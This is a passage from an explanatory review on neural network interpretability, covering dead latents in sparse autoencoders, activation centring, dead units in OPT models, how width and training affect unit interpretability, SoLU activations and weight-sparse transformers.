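With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The bias learns slowly because large inputs multiply the effect of a change in a latent's weights, but not the effect of a change in the bias. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the average activation first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When the researchers trained only the bias at γ = 20, the bias covered 99 percent of the distance to the average in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87 percent after a million steps.

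Dead latents can therefore recover at very different speeds in two layers with the same γ. Layers of AlphaFold3 and ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with 98 percent of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's average activation was 160 times farther from zero than ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3 and 83 percent for ESM3.

### Centring the activations

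The simplest remedy is to initialise the shared bias at the centre of the activations, so that training begins with no shift. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, and about 25 percent with AuxK. With centring, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

The choice of centre can change the share of latents that are dead at the start. Simon and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few very large activations can pull the average away from the rest. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the average raised the share of dead latents from 57.6 to 91.7 percent, while subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero.

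Centring also failed in the middle layer of the genome model Evo1, where 73 percent of latents were still dead at the start. Four of the layer's 4,096 directions contain 99 percent of the variation, so the latents that happen to line up with those directions are always the ones that activate. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction reduced the share of dead latents to zero.

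Simon and colleagues also checked whether centring gave better latents. On synthetic data with known features, they found the latent most similar in direction to each true feature and averaged those similarities. For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Test | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to true features, synthetic data | 0.38 | 0.97 |
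| protein concepts found, 2,048 latents | 61 | 100 |
| protein concepts found, 8,192 latents | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents found 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times its size found 73. In ESM3, centring also doubled the number of latents with a monosemanticity score above 0.5. This score is high when the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are similar to one another, as measured by a separate model.

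### Whether the surviving latents were mixed

These results show that centring produces a better SAE. They don't show that dead latents had made the live ones respond to mixtures.

Centring doubled the number of ESM3 latents with monosemanticity scores above 0.5, but it also greatly increased the number of live latents. About 1,400 latents were alive before centring, and about 5,000 had scores above zero afterwards. The number of latents to score therefore rose about 3.6 times, so the share above 0.5 fell by more than 40 percent. By this measure, live latents in the uncentred SAE were more often clean than those in the centred one. However, the score is based only on the strongest activations, so it could miss mixing of features at lower activation levels.

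The synthetic test gives the claim more support. The data had 50 dimensions and 100 true features, and the SAEs had 100 latents by default. With that many latents, random directions would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE's score of 0.38 is barely better than chance. If ten latents had each matched a true feature exactly, the score would have been about 0.42. At this level of γ, 10 to 25 percent of latents were typically alive at the end of training, so most of the live latents probably didn't match any single feature.

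A shortage of live latents is only one possible reason. The live latents in the uncentred SAE also had to reconstruct the average activation, because the bias had not yet learned it. This would pull their directions away from the true features even with plenty of live latents. Centring prevented the deaths and also removed the need for latents to reconstruct the average.

The protein concept results point to the same problem. If the uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents lost about 75 percent of them, as in the other ESM3 test, it had about 2,000 live latents. The smaller centred SAE had about as many but found 27 more concepts, so the number of live latents would not explain the difference.

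Reducing the number of dead latents does not guarantee better live ones. When Simon and colleagues rescaled the ESM3 activations to a standard size without centring them in this way, the share of dead latents fell to about 20 percent, but the SAE found fewer biological concepts than the one with no preprocessing.

To isolate the effect of dead latents, researchers could train two SAEs on centred activations and disable latents in one of them during training until it had as few live latents as an SAE trained on uncentred activations. They could then compare how mixed the live latents were in the two SAEs. Simon and colleagues did not run this test.

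### Dead and mixed latents from one objective

Dead and mixed latents may also appear together because the same training objective allows both. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second is dead.

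The squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½ for each feature, or 1 in total. Two clean latents would bring it to zero, but training can stall before reaching that solution. The dead latent gets no gradient. No small change to the live latent's encoder weights lowers the error while the decoder is fixed, and no change to the decoder lowers it while the encoder is fixed.

In this example, though, the mixed latent does no better on the objective than a clean one would, even with one of the two latents dead. If the live latent represented only the first feature, the error would be 0 for that feature and 1 for the missing one, which is also 1 in total.

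Tang and colleagues prove that such stalling points are common when features are rare and the SAE has at least as many latents as features. In this setting, an arrangement occurs at some stalling point if the encoder can produce it, each feature activates exactly one latent, and at least one latent responds to several features.

If a sparse autoencoder has as many latents as there are features, and each feature activates only one latent, then two features sharing a latent leave at least one other latent dead. With 100 features and 100 latents, for example, at most 99 latents can be in use. A latent may represent two features because another latent died, or a latent may be dead because another latent already represents the feature it would have represented.

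Resampling can move an SAE away from such a point. When Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, resampling after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss. That comparison covered only the loss, so we can't tell from it whether the latents became cleaner.

### Feature starvation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values. When several latents have similar directions, a tiny change in the input can change which of them best balances accuracy and sparsity. An encoder that computes each latent with only a weighted sum and a ReLU can't follow these jumps. Some latents "starve", meaning that their weighted sums end up below zero on every input.

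One proposed SAE adds a penalty on squared activations and an adjustable penalty for each latent. The table compares it with a TopK SAE, with about 16 active latents per input for the synthetic data and 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Data | Dead, TopK | Dead, new design | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new design |
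|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic, similar directions | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

On Llama, the new design had fewer dead latents but was much worse at reconstructing the activations. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the TopK SAEs without AuxK, which gives the new design an advantage in the comparison. On the small language model Pythia 70M, with about 16 active latents, the TopK SAE had fewer dead latents, at 2.3 percent compared with 6.6 percent for the new design.

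It isn't clear why the new design keeps more latents alive. Its formula gives a smaller penalty to latents that are often active, but Chaudhry and colleagues later attribute the result to a larger penalty on them. The offset may also have contributed in the synthetic test. All the features there shared a large common direction, so if their strengths were positive, the average activation was probably far from zero.

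Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, but they found that the two most similar directions in the TopK SAE on Llama were practically identical. If both latents were alive, the SAE was using two latents for one direction while about 80 percent of its latents were dead. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the SAE simply had too few live latents.

### Dead latents as a measure of quality

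A high share of dead latents is therefore poor evidence that the rest are mixed. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* about transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In Gemma 3 4B, they found a larger share of dead latents in early layers than in middle ones. They suggest that the transcoder may have been too small to separate the features fully, so training settled on a compact group of latents and left the others unused. Under this hypothesis, which they did not test, the failure to separate features leads to the dead latents.

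A low share of dead latents can be misleading too. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat the absence of dead latents and monosemanticity as separate requirements. They describe "feature sharding", in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Sharding can put otherwise dead latents to use without representing any new concept. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction had a similar effect on the model's output.

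Zhang and Wang also tested latents in more than 600 SAEs by asking a language model to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they would activate a latent, given only a description of it. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1 percent for the rest. The latents that contributed most were therefore slightly harder to describe. This could matter when latents die and a few of the remaining ones produce most of the activation, but Zhang and Wang did not vary the number of dead latents to test this.

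### From latents to a network's own units

The formula for death by ReLU should also apply to new units in an ordinary layer if their weights point in random directions and their biases are zero. In Norton's game-playing agents, subtracting the average screen kept far more units alive, which is consistent with this prediction.

The deaths caused by TopK don't occur in most networks, because any number of ordinary ReLU units can be active at once. This difference is important at high offsets. At γ = 40, the formulas give 46 percent dead units in an ordinary ReLU layer and 99 percent dead latents in a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents. Recovery may also differ, because an SAE trains on fixed activations. Its dead latents can recover only when the shared bias changes, whereas changes in earlier layers can revive an ordinary unit.

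The results on cleanness are harder to apply to ordinary networks, because these can drop features and usually have no penalty that favours clean units. Roy and colleagues trained a combined VAE and SAE, and the network was still learning while the SAE's latents died. In most studies, however, researchers train the SAE after the model is finished. Reviving dead latents may then reveal more of the model's features, but it does not change how mixed the model's own units are.

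## Whether networks with more working units have cleaner ones

Chanin and colleagues made an SAE's latents cleaner by adding more of them. If ordinary networks behave the same way, networks with more working units should have cleaner units. Comparisons between whole models can test this, but few change only the number of units. A larger network usually learns more features too, so each unit may still represent just as many. Networks also differ in how many units are active at once and in their training objectives, and either difference can make units cleaner or more mixed even if the number of units stays the same.

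### Dead units and word detectors in the OPT models

The OPT language models seem to be evidence against the claim that networks with more working units have cleaner ones, because the first half of the network contains both the dead units and many word detectors. Voita and colleagues compared versions with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, all with ReLU units, and found that larger models had a larger share of dead units and also more detectors.

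A unit counted as a detector if at least 95 percent of its firings came from a group of at most five tokens and it fired at least 95 percent of the time when any of them appeared. These two percentages are the unit's precision and recall, the measures used earlier for the HTML unit. In the largest model, 5,351 units qualified. One detected "weather" with or without a capital letter, and another detected "school", "schools" and "schooling".

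The model has 64 layers of 36,864 units, and the detectors are only about 0.2 percent of them. Many other live units in the early layers fired mostly on a handful of tokens but missed some of their occurrences. The counts don't show whether the non-detectors were clean or mixed. They also don't show that units in later layers were more mixed, because a clean unit for an abstract idea would fire on many different tokens and fail the test.

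The larger models also had more live units, despite their higher share of dead ones. If 70 percent of the units in a layer of the largest model are dead, about 11,000 still work, while a layer of the smallest model has only 3,072 units in total. A layer with a high share of dead units may therefore still have more working units than it needs.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have dead units because they may have more units than features to represent. These layers mostly represent simple features such as words and short phrases, and there may be few enough of these for each to have its own unit. Later layers represent a much larger range of meanings, so every unit is in use. This explanation would still hold if some of the "dead" units actually detected rare patterns.

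A high firing threshold could also produce both clean and dead units. A unit with a high threshold doesn't fire on weak signals from overlapping features, which keeps it clean. If the threshold is even higher, the unit never fires. Two observations fit this idea. In the layers with the most dead units, the live units fired least often. The 350-million-parameter model, which applies layer normalisation (a rescaling of a layer's values) at a different point from the others, had neither dead units nor units that fired on only a few tokens, though this is only one model.

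In the largest model, each layer also mostly had detectors for tokens that earlier layers did not cover. No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000. Theories of superposition usually consider one layer at a time. In a deep network, if one layer is short of units, another layer might represent a feature that the first would otherwise have to mix with its own.

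Counting exact zeros doesn't work in models without ReLUs. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead counted dormant units in GELU models, but did not test whether the other units were clean.

### Human judgements of larger vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the idea that larger models should have more interpretable units because they need superposition less. They compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

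For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated the unit more. The researchers tested about 84 units per model, with about 30 people judging each.

Participants were right about 80 percent of the time for each of the nine models, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did no better with any model than with GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. The models included ResNet-50 and a version of it with wider layers, and the researchers found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine.

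These results came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were among those that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most activating images with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. They doubt that the unit behaved differently on these images, because the distribution of each unit's activations had a single peak. But a unit that responds to two features can also have a single peak if the features produce overlapping ranges of activation, so mixed features could still explain some of the fall.

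The task measures how predictable a unit is, which is not quite the same as how clean it is. As with the score used on pruned networks, a mixed unit can do well if the images that strongly activate it include each kind of thing it responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed for two of the nine models that participants can also answer correctly without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. The original scores were 83 and 80 percent, so ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scored 26 to 27 points above its own,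 which reverses their order. Small differences between models in the 2023 study therefore mean little, including those that seemed to favour older designs.

### An automated score for 835 models

Collecting human judgements for whole networks is too expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program produces the MIS, the score that von Rad and Seuffert used on pruned networks. For single units, the MIS correlated at 0.80 with human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

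The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, but some models had a second group that scored close to chance. The low-scoring group could exist because a shortage mixed some units heavily and left others clean, as in several of the toy models, or because some units detected features that people have no name for.

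The averages exclude units whose output never changes, including dead ones, so they describe only working units. Comparing the number of excluded units in each layer with the scores of the remaining units would directly test the claim about dead units.

However, the score may not detect the mixing. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between the scores of a layer's own units and those of SAE latents trained on the same layer. If the SAEs had separated mixed features, a score sensitive to mixing should have been higher for the latents.

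### The effect of width

The automated study gives some support to the idea that more units make each one cleaner, since wider layers within a model tended to have higher scores. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into five groups by relative width and correlated each group's width with its average score. The correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalisation layers. Averaging over large groups hides most of the variation between layers. Later layers also scored higher, and many image networks get wider with depth, so some of the apparent effect of width may be an effect of depth.

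Results from language models are less encouraging, because the share of units that looked clean did not grow with model size. For *Softmax Linear Units*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic judged units from ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They could quickly find an explanation for about 35 percent of units in the small models and 33 percent in the largest. The larger models had far more units, but they probably also represented more features, so the number of units per feature may have changed little.

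Jermyn and colleagues isolated the effect of width by varying the number of ReLU units in their toy networks while keeping the same 512 features. Adding units lowered the loss until there were more units than features, after which it helped little. The number of clean units continued to rise, but the share of clean units was highest when there was one unit per feature. A network with 1,024 units can represent each of the 512 features on one clean unit and still have only half its units clean.

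Width also affected whether clean units were beneficial. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks that started with negative biases to networks that started with biases near zero. The networks with negative starting biases ended up with more clean units.

| Units for 512 features | Loss of the cleaner networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | about the same |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | slightly lower |

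This is good evidence for part of the scarcity argument. Mixing gave a small advantage in some networks without spare units and became a disadvantage once there were more units than features. But the learning-rate tests showed that having enough units did not guarantee clean units.

Even a layer with plenty of units can receive inputs that compress many features into too few numbers, and adding units can't restore the information this loses. The cleanest networks still had 33 heavily mixed units when the features were compressed into 32 numbers, 65 with 64 numbers and 130 with 128. When features were so common that an average input contained about 128 of them, twice as many as the 64 numbers carrying them, almost no clean units were left.

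### Making activity sparser

The negative biases that kept units clean in these toy networks could also stop them from firing. At the highest learning rate, some networks that started with negative biases also had units whose biases were very negative and which hardly ever fired, even when several features were present. This mix of clean and nearly dead units resembles the early layers of OPT.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried penalising the total output of the units, which makes activity sparse more directly. The best penalty strength produced about as many clean units as the negative biases did. A stronger penalty raised the loss, and a weaker one left more units mixed.

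*Softmax Linear Units* applies a related idea to language models. It replaces the usual activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each unit's input sum by a share that depends on all the sums in the layer:

SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ × exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Large sums get most of the share, so they suppress small ones. For example, a layer of eight units might have two features of equal strength, one on a single unit and the other spread over four.

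| | Feature on one unit | Feature spread over four units |
|---|---|---|
| input sums | 4 on one unit, 0 on seven | 2 on four units, 0 on four |
| after SoLU | 3.5 and 0 | 0.44 and 0 |
| after layer normalisation | 2.6 and −0.4 | 1 and −1 |

SoLU keeps most of the first feature but only about a fifth of the second, so training favours putting features on single units. With SoLU, the share of units that evaluators could explain rose from about 35 to 60 percent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the 64-layer model. The researchers suggest that units in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which people are less likely to recognise in a minute or two.

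SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers recovered this loss by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average output and divides by the standard deviation. As the last row of the table shows, this step also makes the spread-out feature as strong overall as the other one, so later layers can use it even though its outputs were small at the point where the evaluators looked.

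One researcher checked for hidden features by sorting about a thousand examples for a unit that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after layer normalisation than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which stage, but it suggests that SoLU had moved some of the mixing into small outputs. The evaluators saw only text that activated a unit strongly, and counted the unit as interpretable if one rule explained 80 percent of its strongest activations. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure because it doesn't show whether a unit is clean when it activates weakly.

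SoLU lowered performance when used without layer normalisation, which is indirect evidence that mixed features are useful to a language model. It doesn't prove that the model was short of units, since SoLU could also have made training harder. In a 16-layer model, adding layer normalisation without SoLU gave about half the increase in explainable units, so sparse activity was not the only influence.

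Rare firing does not reliably identify clean units either. In the 2023 study of vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit fired and how well people could predict its firing.

### Making connections sparser

A network can also have few connections instead of few active units. Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training, hoping that the computing this saved would allow wider layers. Removing even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computing.

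In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, and the connections were determined during training. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

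For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do the task, called a circuit. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, as in the ablation experiments described earlier. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

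One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with a circuit of nine connections. The first layer produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

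Gao and colleagues also checked whether the parts of this circuit did other things on other text. Only some had the same single meaning across the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models.

Among these models, wider ones had both lower loss and smaller circuits when the number of nonzero weights was held constant. This is some of the best evidence from language models that more units can make a network easier to understand. But each unit in a wider model also had fewer connections, which may be why width helped. At a fixed width, removing more weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss.

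The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Training also leaves many dead units, which the researchers consider a waste of computing. As in OPT, some of the other units were still clean. The researchers suggest that the remaining mixing might disappear if layers had millions of units instead of thousands, or that a little mixing may always be useful.

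*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from units to single weights. It compares sparse models with ordinary ones, including a matched pair trained on simple stories, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but far fewer in ordinary models. A weight connects two units, and it is hard to explain if either unit represents a mixture of features. The result is therefore indirect evidence that the sparse models' units are cleaner too.

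### What training rewards

Units can become easier or harder to interpret while their number stays the same. In the automated study, Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learned simple features, such as colours, and later replaced them with more complex ones. If so, the score fell because the features became harder to recognise, not necessarily because the units became more mixed.

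Colin and colleagues compared models of the same width that were trained in different ways. They showed people images that activated an SAE latent and asked them to click where the latent would respond in a new image. In this test, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Width | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 384 | labelled images | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | 768 | labelled images | 86.0 |
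| CLIP | 768 | images and text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 768 | images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 768 | images and text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 768 | images alone | 71.0 |

Doubling the width of the model trained on labels raised the score by about 6 points. Among models of the same width, scores differed by up to 15 points. These models differed in training data as well as objective, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. The wider models' SAEs also had twice as many latents as the narrow model's. Because the test measured latents, it can't show how mixed the models' own units were.

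The best predictor of a model's score was how tightly its features focused on small areas of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models. The 2023 study had found no such reliable relationship among single units. Six models is a small sample, but DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 at the same width.
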